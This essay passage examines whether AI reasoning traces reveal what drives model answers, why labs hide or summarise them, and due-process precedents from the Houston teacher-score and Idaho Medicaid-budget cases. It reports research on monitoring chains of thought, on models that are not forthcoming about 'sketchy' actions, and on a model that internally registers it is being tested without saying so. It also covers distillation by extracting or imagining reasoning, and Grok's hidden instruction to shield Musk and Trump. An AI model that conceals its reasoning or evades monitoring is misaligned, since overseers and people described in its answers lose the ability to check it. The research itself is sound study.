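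### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Some researchers think the hint experiments make traces look worse than they are. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that the usual hints are trivially easy to use. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.) A model can copy the professor's answer without writing anything down. If it needs written steps to use a hint, those steps should appear in the trace.

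METR tested this by giving models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. The 131 clues varied in difficulty. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The models could not use some of the clues without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with those clues, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how the model worked it out.

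That is a looser definition of faithfulness than Anthropic's. When METR counted only traces that mentioned the clue as faithful, the models were unreliable even on the complex clues. But a detector built on OpenAI's o3, which was given the problem and the trace but not the clue, identified 99 per cent of the runs in which the model had used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the others. It did about as well on the easy clues, so a trace can show that a model used a clue even if it doesn't mention the clue. The researchers had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and they acknowledge that this could have produced more mentions than usual.

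An earlier essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, criticises the kind of test that Lanham and colleagues used. Its example is a person who is forced to say that everyone in France speaks Italian and regains control just before naming the main language of Paris. "French" would be the right answer, but the test would count it as unfaithful because it does not follow from the words before it. Larger models did worse on Lanham's tests, perhaps because they already knew more of the answers. The essay also argues that people leave factors out of their explanations all the time, and nobody concludes from this that explanations are useless.

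These are good arguments for reading traces, especially for a safety researcher who wants to catch a model planning sabotage, since that planning would probably take a lot of written reasoning. They help less when the dispute is about a factor the trace omits. If the law forbids a lender to consider religion, a trace that accurately reports every factor except religion leaves out the one that would make the decision unlawful.

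Claims about people differ in how much reasoning they require. At one extreme, a model compares several court records, dates of birth and addresses to decide whether an applicant is the woman in a fraud case. This task resembles METR's harder clues, and a mistake such as treating two birth dates as the same should be visible in the trace. A trace would probably help an affected person most in a case like this.

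Repeating an accusation from a search result takes almost no reasoning, so the model could do it without mentioning it in the trace, although the video experiment suggests that it would usually cite the source. If the accusation comes from training, as it may have in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case, the trace might state it as a fact. That would show when the accusation first appeared but not where it came from.

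Reasoning traces are probably least likely to show what decided the answer when the answer is a score or an overall judgment. A model can rate an applicant slightly lower because of their name or writing style without needing written steps to do so. The trace will then contain only respectable reasons, which the model could have weighed in the applicant's favor.

### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

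Even a complete trace helps only if somebody can interpret it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took traces that two models had written for simple maths problems. They removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the removed sentence had affected it. They then showed 80 people four earlier sentences and asked which had affected the later one.

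The participants, all of whom had university degrees, chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48 per cent, and taking longer did not help. When at least half of them chose the same answer, it was right only 40 per cent of the time.

The test may be harder than anything an affected person would face. In one example, the model is working out how far a man runs each week, and the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model began its next sentence differently. That doesn't mean the model's final answer depended on the remark. A person disputing an accusation wants to know which sentence changed the conclusion, and Levy and colleagues did not test that. Their result still casts doubt on any claim to see, just from reading a trace, that one line led to another. A better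 method would be to remove the line and run the model again, as they did.

### Whether a trace helps readers reject a false answer

Unlike the applicant, the employer does not know whether the accusation is true. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people in a similar position. They gave high school graduates science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most of them could not solve, along with an AI's answers. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer, and others also saw the reasoning trace, a summary of it or an explanation written afterwards.

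The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall that Palod and colleagues report.

| What participants saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and trace summary | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
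| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the trace made people much more willing to accept right answers and hardly changed how they treated wrong ones. People who saw the trace judged 60 per cent of the answers correctly, while those who saw only the answer judged 54 per cent correctly. These results support a milder conclusion than the one Palod and colleagues draw, which is that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct.

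This is little comfort to someone who has been falsely accused. Only the last column applies to her, and it shows that the trace did not help people reject wrong answers. The arguments for and against did best, but each group had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so the gap of six percentage points could easily be chance.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read reasoning that contained deliberate errors. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, and they had the most trouble noticing missing steps. An employer who already doubts an applicant may therefore find a flawed trace convincing, and is unlikely to notice if it leaves out what led to the accusation.

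Links to sources may protect the applicant better than a trace would. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources made them rely less on incorrect ones. That benefit presumably depends on people opening the links, which few do.

### Translating a model's internal activity

A factor that never appears in the trace may still be detectable inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this, built at Anthropic. The tool starts from an activation, a long list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one point in the text. One copy of the model turns the list into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the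 description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the internal state.

The tool found things that the model had not written. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was taking a test, but its text did not mention this. The tool's descriptions also included characteristics of users, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from the conversation.

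A lender could use a tool like this to check whether its model had registered an applicant's religion. That would not prove that religion affected the decision, since a model may register many things that make no difference. To test for an effect, the lender would still have to change the application and compare the results. The tool's descriptions could also be wrong, because the training does not directly reward accuracy.

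In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team considers it increasingly urgent to improve and use methods that directly monitor a model's internal activity, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. These methods require access to the model's weights, so an affected person could use them on a closed model only if the company granted access or a court ordered it to.

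## OpenAI's decision to hide reasoning traces, and what other labs do

Much of the research on reasoning traces has used models whose developers let outsiders read them. OpenAI chose to hide the traces of o1, its first reasoning model, when it released the model on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gives four reasons: the value of unedited traces for monitoring, the risk of showing users unsuitable text, user experience and competitive advantage. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages and hoped to make up for some of them by training o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

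ChatGPT users saw a machine-written summary of o1's reasoning. Developers who built products on o1 received no summary, although they paid for every reasoning token. The software developer Willison (2024) objected in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that he could no longer see how the model had evaluated his prompts. People described in an answer have a different interest in seeing the reasoning, which OpenAI did not discuss.

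### Leaving the trace alone so that OpenAI can monitor it

OpenAI wants to be able to check reasoning traces for misconduct, such as signs that a model is manipulating a user. Training a model to keep its trace presentable may teach it to omit objectionable reasoning while still acting on it, which makes the trace a poorer record. OpenAI therefore said it could not train the trace to comply with its policies or to please users. Without that training, a trace may contain text that OpenAI does not want users to read, so the company decided to hide it.

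There is now good evidence that traces are worth protecting. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of how well a monitor, usually another model, can work out facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the trace did substantially better than one that saw only answers and actions.

The study's preliminary results include a test in which researchers asked models follow-up questions about what they had just done, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". The monitor got more information from the replies and the reasoning traces behind them than from the replies alone. OpenAI concluded that the models were not forthcoming in their answers to users. Someone in Robby Starbuck's position who asks a chatbot to explain an accusation therefore gets the less informative text, while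 the company keeps the reasoning traces.

OpenAI's argument is weakest where it moves from monitoring traces to hiding them. Showing someone a trace does not change it, but embarrassing traces could tempt a company to train its models to write more respectable ones. A company can reduce that temptation by having a separate model rewrite the trace for users, as Anthropic does, without passing the rewritten version back to the model that did the reasoning. Lawsuits could create a stronger temptation, because a company that expected to see its traces in court would have a reason to make them look innocent or delete them quickly.

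It is also unclear how much OpenAI shaped o1's traces. The 2024 announcement describes "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought" and teaching the model to reason about safety rules. This is consistent with the rest of the announcement if OpenAI taught o1 how to apply the rules but did not penalise it for what it then wrote, but outsiders cannot check this. A trace that contained a rule against accusing private individuals might reflect the teaching more than whatever determined the answer.

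### Accusations that the model considered and dropped

The unsuitable text that concerns OpenAI could harm affected people as well as the company's reputation. Suppose the model finds a report of a fraud conviction against someone with the same name as the job applicant. It writes in its trace that the two may be the same person, then compares their birth dates and concludes that they are not. Its answer doesn't mention fraud, but an employer who opens the trace will see the accusation and may not read as far as the correction.

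Showing every trace to every user would therefore expose some false accusations but also spread some. That risk is a much weaker reason to hide the trace from the applicant herself, since she already knows she is not the woman in the report.

### Learning from a rival's model

OpenAI's competitive concern is mainly about distillation, which the AI policy researcher Toner (2026) defined for a US Senate committee as prompting one model to produce outputs that can be used to train another. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival that collects only answers can train its model to imitate them. If it also has the traces, it can train the model on the steps that led to each answer, which is especially useful for hard problems in mathematics or programming.

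OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of using distillation to build R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported a similar accusation against Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, on 30 September.

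Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detail. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning with tools, programming, computer vision |
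| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |

The companies making these accusations compete with the companies they accuse. In a statement about Kimi K3 (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*), China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. After several US agencies issued an advisory in September 2026, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

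Hiding traces does not stop distillation. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. The Stack's *Stolen valor* describes research from August 2026 reporting that outsiders could obtain hidden traces from leading American models. Still, hiding traces probably makes copying slower and more expensive, and a company could reasonably think that worthwhile.

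A rival wants many examples of reasoning that leads to good answers, and doesn't much care whether they are the model's original text. The applicant needs only one trace, but it is of little use to her unless it is the original. Giving her a few lines of it, or letting a judge read all of it, would add almost nothing to what a rival could already collect. Competition is therefore a poor reason to refuse to show a court one trace, though it is a fair reason not to publish every trace.

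Measures against distillation can also hinder an affected person. According to Anthropic, several recent Claude models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in an answer, and the system labels such a refusal "reasoning_extraction". The applicant could get this refusal if she asked Claude exactly how it had reasoned about her. She wouldn't lose much, because the reply would have been a self-explanation, not the employer's trace.

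### What the companies show now

Some American companies now show less of their models' reasoning than they did in early 2025. Anthropic gave developers the full trace of Claude Sonnet 3.7. With the Claude 4 models, developers received a summary and could ask the sales team for the full text in rare cases, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made a similar change. *xAI Grok 3 Mini Reasoning Beta*, a page from Box, which offers other companies' models to its customers, lists the raw traces of that April 2025 model as accessible. Developers who use Grok 4.7 receive summaries.

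Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek showed R1's full trace to all users. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), an essay from the Social Science Research Council, says this was hugely popular and put pressure on Western companies to be more open. That pressure doesn't seem to have lasted.

The next table compares the options in developer guides from OpenAI (*Reasoning models*), xAI (*Reasoning*), DeepSeek (*Thinking Mode*), Google and Anthropic. OpenAI and Google have released newer models than the ones listed.

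| Company and model | Full trace in readable form | Summary | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | No | On request | On request |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | No | On request | Yes |
| Google, Gemini 3 | No | On request | In some responses |
| xAI, Grok 4.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Yes | No | No |

The company's servers decode the encrypted copy when the developer's software sends it back, so a conversation can continue without the company having to store the reasoning.

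These terms apply to developers. People who use a chatbot or a hiring program see whatever the product's maker decides to display. ChatGPT users still see only summaries, according to *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post.

Whoever runs an open-weight model receives everything it writes. LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, a guide to software for running such models, describes how to separate DeepSeek-R1's and Qwen3's reasoning from the answer that follows. If a hiring firm ran one of these models on its own computers, it could keep all the traces, and an applicant would have to request them from the firm, not from an AI lab.

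### What a summary can leave out

OpenAI says a reasoning trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. A summary of a long trace has to leave out nearly all of the text. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the "key ideas", which is probably enough for a developer who wants to know why a program failed, but in a dispute about a person, the part that matters may be a minor detail that the summary leaves out.

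Suppose the trace about the applicant notes that the woman in the court report is 52 and the applicant seems to be about 30, but treats them as the same person because the name is unusual. A summary might reduce this to "I found a fraud conviction in court records." That accurately describes the main step, but it omits the age mismatch and the weak reason for ignoring it, which the applicant would need to show an employer. The model that writes the summary has no way to identify which detail someone will later dispute, and it can also introduce its own errors.

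The effect on the evidence can be large. Let m be the chance that a trace mentions a factor that influenced the answer, and s the chance that the summary keeps the mention. A person who reads only the summary then sees the factor with probability m × s. Take m = 0.7, the overall rate in Young's experiment with 12 models, and suppose that s = 0.5. The summary mentions the factor in 35 per cent of the cases where the model used it. If it was equally likely beforehand that a lender's model did or did not use an applicant's religion, and summaries never mention unused factors, a summary with no mention of religion leaves this probability:

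P(used | no mention) = (1 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35 + 1) = 0.65 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 0.39

The corresponding figure for the full trace was 23 per cent. The value of s is only an illustration. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* noted in June 2025 that there were no tools for checking how faithful the summaries were to the full traces. Outsiders can't check this for a closed model because they have only the summaries. Researchers could get an estimate by having one open-weight model summarise another's traces and counting how many of the relevant details survive.

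Sometimes there is no summary at all. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply apparently from OpenAI staff confirms that o3 sometimes returned none, particularly when the developer had given the model tools. That is unfortunate for affected people, because web search is one such tool. In *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese version of its developer guide, Google likewise warns developers to expect empty or missing summaries. Anthropic's system may also withhold parts of a trace for safety reasons and send the developer encrypted text instead.

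### What users found in Grok's reasoning

Two incidents involving Grok are among the best arguments for letting users see traces. In February 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 3, users asked it who spread the most misinformation and opened its reasoning. The trace mentioned an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction was real. He said an employee had added it without approval and the company had reversed the change.

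The trace was good evidence because xAI had included the instruction in the text it gave the model, so the model could repeat it. Other users could ask the same question and look for the same instruction. As far as anyone knows, no such text supported Gemini's claim that Google had deliberately built in a bias against Starbuck. When a trace cites a specific instruction, the company can also confirm or deny it. A summary might have reduced the instruction to a phrase about weighing different sources.

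In July 2025, users asked Grok 4 to say in one word which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Before answering, it searched Elon Musk's social network, X, for his posts on the subject, and the search appeared on the screen. xAI later explained that when users asked for Grok's opinion, the model reasoned that it had none as an AI but that xAI had made it, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed Grok's instructions to prevent this.

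The main evidence in this case was the search. A logged search query records what the system did, so it does not raise the same doubts about faithfulness as a model's description of its reasons. A company could also show the queries without revealing the rest of the trace. If the query behind the false claim that the applicant had a conviction combined her name with "fraud" before the system had found anything against her, she would have a good idea of where the error began.

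However, both faults affected answers to questions that anyone could ask, which gave many users a chance to notice them. A false claim about the applicant may appear only once, to an employer who has no reason to examine the trace.

### A trace in someone else's conversation

Even if the employer's chatbot displayed its full trace, the applicant would still have a problem, because the trace is part of the employer's conversation. The employer may have pasted in interview notes or other candidates' CVs, and the model may repeat any of this as it reasons. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* reports evidence that an encrypted trace contained a social security number that the model had been reasoning about.

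In other cases, the user may need protection from the person the answer describes. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her husband's behaviour is dangerous and how she could leave safely. The trace will contain claims about him, some possibly false. If he had a right to every trace that mentioned him, he could learn what she had asked and what she was planning. Removing her name would not help, because he would recognise the events. Even confirming that such a trace existed could put her at risk.

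The trace may also no longer exist, or may never have existed. Some Claude models can skip reasoning when a request is simple, as "Who is this person?" may well be. OpenAI's system normally keeps earlier questions and answers in a conversation but removes the reasoning. If the employer asks a day later why the answer mentioned fraud, the model usually cannot access the reasoning behind it. The newest Claude models keep earlier reasoning in the conversation.

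The developer guides give little detail about how long the companies keep traces on their own servers. xAI says it may store Grok 4.7's trace to continue a conversation, but not if the developer requests the encrypted copy. Some OpenAI customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which their own software must pass the encrypted reasoning from one request to the next.

That encrypted copy might help an affected person. If the hiring firm saved the model's complete response, it may still have the encrypted reasoning after the AI company has deleted its own copy. A court could in principle order the firm to hand over the file and the AI company to decrypt it, but this would work only if the AI company still had the key.

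### Who should get to read it

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes different levels of access. Businesses that use AI for critical work would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would get decision processes they can audit. People whom the answers describe are not on the list. They could gain access in at least three ways:

- the company shows the full trace to every user
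- the company gives the affected person the passages about her
- a court or regulator inspects the trace in confidence

Showing full traces to every user would help most with faults like Grok's, which become obvious once enough people look. It would help the applicant little, because she would depend on the employer to read the trace and pass it on. It would also reveal accusations against her that the model had rejected, and give rival labs the most material for distillation.

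Releasing only the relevant passages would give the applicant evidence of her own, and a few lines would be of little use to a rival. But the company would choose the lines, and it might miss one that referred to her as "the candidate" or leave out the leading question that prompted the accusation. It would also have to check that the passage was about her and not a namesake, since confusing the two may have caused the problem. The wife in the earlier example would still be at risk unless the company could refuse requests like her husband's without revealing why.

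A court or regulator could read the whole trace, including the user's question, and keep it confidential. European law already has such a procedure for trade secrets. An inspector could also order an experiment, such as deleting a sentence from the trace and running the model again. But this would be expensive and slow. Few people will go to court over a rejected job application, and the trace may be gone by the time a judge orders an inspection.

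Courts can order companies to keep records. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in 2025 to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A sample like that would not help the applicant, who would need those details to find the answer about her.

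A combination seems best for a dispute like hers. Her complaint would require the AI company and the hiring firm to preserve the question, the answer, any search queries and the trace before anyone decided who could read them. The AI company would then release the accusation and the passages that support it, unless doing so could endanger the user. If she thought something was missing, an independent reviewer could inspect the full record. Preservation is most urgent because a reviewer can correct a bad decision about access but can't recover a deleted trace.

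## Checking a score without access to its data: the Houston teachers' case

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with a private company's secret software and treated low ratings as grounds for dismissal. Neither the teachers nor the district could check the ratings. In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers could take to trial their claim that this was unconstitutional.

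### How Houston scored its teachers

The method, called value-added modelling, tries to measure how much a teacher contributes to pupils' results on standardised tests. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes the version that Houston licensed from the software company SAS. Roughly, the software compared the growth in a class's test scores with the state average for the same grade or course. It then converted the result into an index:

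index = raw score ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain the raw score is. An index between −1 and 1 meant the class had made the expected progress. An index of 2 or higher received the top rating, and one below −2 received the lowest.

In 2012 the district made low value-added results a reason for not renewing a teacher's contract. It set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals partly on whether the district met this goal. Only 20 to 25 per cent of these teachers left in each of the three school years to 2014, far short of the goal. The district said it had never dismissed anyone solely over a score, but Judge Stephen Smith thought its own records indicated otherwise. The union identified 12 members who had lost their contracts over low scores, all of whom resigned, retired or moved to other posts without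 a termination hearing.

### What due process requires

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Procedural due process requires the government to give the person notice of its reasons and a hearing at which to answer them. This requirement applies only if the person has a protected interest. A job can count as property if the employer may not end it at will, and most of the Houston teachers had that protection at least until their current contracts ran out.

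How much notice and what kind of hearing depend on a test that the Supreme Court set out in Justice Powell's opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that he was entitled to a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court weighed three factors:

1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
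3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Eldridge lost. The Court thought an early hearing would add little, because these decisions rested mainly on doctors' written reports and he could have a full hearing later. It also pointed out that a claimant's representative could see everything the agency had relied on.

Texas law gave a Houston teacher a hearing before dismissal, with the right to bring a representative, cross-examine witnesses and present evidence. But the most damaging evidence against her came from software she could not examine.

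### Why the teachers could not check their scores

The district gave teachers an overview of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the pupils linked to them, with the share of each pupil's teaching that the teacher was responsible for. Teachers could not see all the test results behind a score, and SAS treated its algorithms and code as trade secrets. The district didn't have the code either, and it didn't verify or audit the scores SAS sent. It conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert, who had much more access than any teacher, could not reproduce the scores either.

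Finding a mistake might not have helped a teacher, because the district said that correcting it meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's results. Judge Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility" and concluded that nobody could verify one score without the data behind all of them. He may have exaggerated the effect of a single error, since one pupil's wrong result would barely move a statewide average. But even a small change could alter a teacher's rating, because a teacher at −2.01 received a worse rating than one at −1.99.

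Judge Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director, but the appeals court held that due process required a chance to run their own tests. Smith applied the same rule to the teachers' scores. He thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because urine tests for drugs are widely accepted, while experts still argue over whether value-added scores measure good teaching.

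The district argued that the Constitution does not entitle teachers to expose SAS's secrets. The judge agreed, and held that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the secrets protected. This remedy did not include the confidential inspection that European law allows. Secrecy had no direct consequences for SAS, but it meant the district could not lawfully use the product to dismiss people.

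### The claims that failed, and the settlement

The teachers also argued that the scores were volatile and biased against certain kinds of classroom, and therefore an irrational way to judge them. This claim failed because a policy needs only a rational connection to a legitimate goal, and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results. The judge wrote that governments may use "blunt tools". A claim that the system was unconstitutionally vague failed because teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score and had general information about how the system worked. Finally, the teachers alleged a policy of making supervisors align their classroom ratings with the scores. The judge did not think this amounted to unequal treatment under the Constitution.

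So the teachers lost on whether the scores were a good measure and won only on whether they could check the calculation. Judge Smith defined accuracy narrowly for this purpose, as a score that follows SAS's own method with the right data and working software. A score could pass that test and still say little about someone's teaching. Even this partial success was new. Paige and Amrein-Beardsley (2020), in *Houston, We Have a Lawsuit*, note that earlier federal challenges to value-added models had been unsuccessful. (Amrein-Beardsley was an expert witness for the Houston teachers.)

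The case settled in October 2017, before trial. According to the teachers' union, in AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they cannot independently test or challenge, to pay $237,000 in legal costs, and to set up a panel on teacher appraisal. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports that the district had already ended its contract with the vendor in 2016. The promise still mattered, because the district had told the court it was considering value-added models again, including SAS's. Neither account mentions any teacher getting to check an old score.

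### A class of twenty

Suppose a teacher's score is based on 20 pupils. Seventeen are hers, and they gained an average of 2 points more than expected. The other three are from a different class, and they gained an average of 15 points less than expected.

average = (17 × 2 + 3 × (−15)) ÷ 20 = (34 − 45) ÷ 20 = −0.55

Without the three strangers, her average would be 2. Assuming for simplicity that the standard error is 0.5 in both cases, the mistake lowers her index from 4 to −1.1, and her rating from the highest of the five to the second lowest.

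Suppose a language model writes her an explanation that her class grew slightly less than expected, mainly because a few pupils declined sharply, with a suggestion of extra support for them. The explanation is faithful to the calculation but would not expose the error, because it relies on the same wrong data. It could even hurt her by giving a hearing officer a sensible reason for the low score.

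She would spot the error immediately on a class list, because it would include three pupils she had never taught. The Houston teachers did get such a list. But without the pupils' results, she could not show how much the three had lowered her score. She also could not use the list to find a mistyped test result or a fault in the software. Someone would have to check the underlying data and rerun the calculation to find those.

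Replication, which means repeating the calculation to see whether the same number comes out, can't detect a mistake in the list of pupils. Rerunning the software with the same 20 pupils would produce −0.55 again, just as retesting a urine sample would give the same positive result if the laboratory had swapped it with a stranger's. She needs to correct the list before rerunning the calculation.

### Running a language model again

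Replicating a result is harder with a language model, because the same input can produce different answers. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to look for fraud, and the model would classify one woman's claim as fraudulent in 60 runs out of 100. The agency runs it once, and it classifies her claim as fraudulent. A second run would give the opposite answer 40 per cent of the time, a rate of disagreement that a court would probably not accept in a drug test.

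An exact replay would need the same model version, the same input, including any hidden instructions and retrieved pages, and the same random choices. Getting the same text would support the agency's record of what happened, but she would need many fresh runs to learn whether the answer was a fluke. If the model found fraud in only 3 of 100 runs, she could argue that the finding against her was due to chance. If it found fraud in 97, the answer would be stable but could still be wrong, because every run would use the same file. She could then ask the agency to remove a disputed record and repeat the runs, much as Stewart's right to test would allow. A drop from 97 to 5 would be strong evidence that the finding depended on that record.

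The saved input and model version correspond to the urine sample in *Banks*. If the agency deletes the input or the vendor withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the test. By the reasoning in that case, the agency should then not be able to rely on the model's answer as its main evidence. The Houston ruling does not settle the point, since it concerned a conventional statistical model.

### Citron's technological due process

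Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), the main scholarly framework for these problems, predates the Houston case. It argues that procedures designed for human officials fail when software makes the decisions. Programmers can change a rule while translating it into code, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Colorado's benefits system, for example, had caseworkers ask whether food-stamp applicants were beggars, although no federal or state policy called for the question. Hearing officers also tend to trust computers (automation bias), and claimants have trouble overcoming that trust when they can't reconstruct the decision.

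Citron proposed that agencies keep audit trails of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. Vendors would publish their source code, with exceptions for systems such as the federal "No Fly" list. Before launch and whenever a policy changed, agencies would test the software on hypothetical cases written by independent experts. For language models, these tests would probably be more useful than the code, because a model's answers depend mostly on its weights.

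She also argued that courts applying *Mathews* would undervalue expert scrutiny of software. Suppose an expert costs $50,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault that takes $1,000 from each of 2,000 people:

expected benefit to one claimant = 0.1 × $1,000 = $100

expected benefit to everyone affected = 0.1 × 2,000 × $1,000 = $200,000

A court that considers only the claimant in front of it will refuse to require the expert, even though every later case benefits at almost no extra cost once programmers fix the fault. This argument applies only partly to language models. A badly written instruction affects everyone, and the agency can correct it once. But if the model confused two women with the same name in a single run, finding the mistake may help nobody else.

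### What disclosure revealed in Idaho

A year before the Houston ruling, a federal judge in Idaho considered software that set care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. They lived outside institutions and received Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint* alleged that the state had cut some budgets by as much as 42 per cent and kept its methods secret. ACLU of Idaho says the state called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets" until an injunction required it to release its formulas.

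The state sent participants a copy of their own calculation. According to Judge Winmill in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), one woman's calculation started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before further adjustments. But the notices did not explain why a budget had fallen since the previous year. In an earlier ruling quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014), Winmill objected that a notice gave only the general explanation that several factors might have affected the budget.

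The worst faults were in the data behind the dollar amounts, and they emerged from documents and sworn testimony. The state discarded about 1,300 of the 3,512 participants' records it started with because they were plainly erroneous. Many others had ID numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one listed a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. State employees estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 per cent of participants too little money, but the state had never checked how many budgets were inadequate. A participant could not have discovered any of this by checking the sums on her own sheet.

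Before the state abolished human reconsideration, reviewers raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered. That probably overstates the error rate for all budgets, since people with a good reason to complain are more likely to ask for a review. In *Mathews*, the parties' figures for successful appeals ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent, depending on what they counted.

Winmill held that the tool was unreliable enough to violate due process. He also applied the three *Mathews* factors to the release of a confidential assessment booklet, whose publisher feared that copying would hurt sales. He decided that the risk of scoring mistakes mattered more and that the state could protect the publisher by releasing only the relevant pages under a court order. Because many participants could not manage an appeal alone, he required the state to find each of them a suitable representative before confirming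 a cut. Someone who receives a long reasoning trace may need similar help.

The state agreed to build a new tool in a settlement that the court approved in January 2017. By late 2025 it had still not introduced a fair one, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Disclosure exposed the errors, but the injunction has kept people's care in place by holding each participant's budget at the highest level they have received since July 2011, a rule explained in Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

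### Weighing the disclosure of a model's reasoning

Suppose Idaho replaced its formula with a language model that read each person's file and proposed a budget, and a woman whose budget was cut asked for the model's reasoning trace. Her interest would be very strong, because the cut could take away the care that lets her live at home.

How well the trace protected her would depend on the mistake, since a misread medical report is more likely to show up in it than whatever decided an overall judgement of her needs. The documents the model had read would often be more useful, since she might find another patient's report among them. A court could reasonably order the state to provide the documents and rerun the model first, and to provide the trace as well if it still existed.

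The state could point out that under *Mathews*, courts consider the risk of error across most cases, "not the rare exceptions". If careful testing showed that the model was nearly always right, this would be a serious argument against extra safeguards. Idaho had no such tests for its old formula, and Houston did not audit its scores.

As for the government's interest, saving a trace costs little, though the state might have to remove other people's details before releasing it. If the vendor refused to disclose it, a protective order like the one Winmill suggested could address much of the vendor's concern. If the vendor still refused and the woman had no other way to check the decision, the Houston ruling would support an order to stop using the model for such cuts. Public agencies therefore have good reason to negotiate access to these records before they buy a system.

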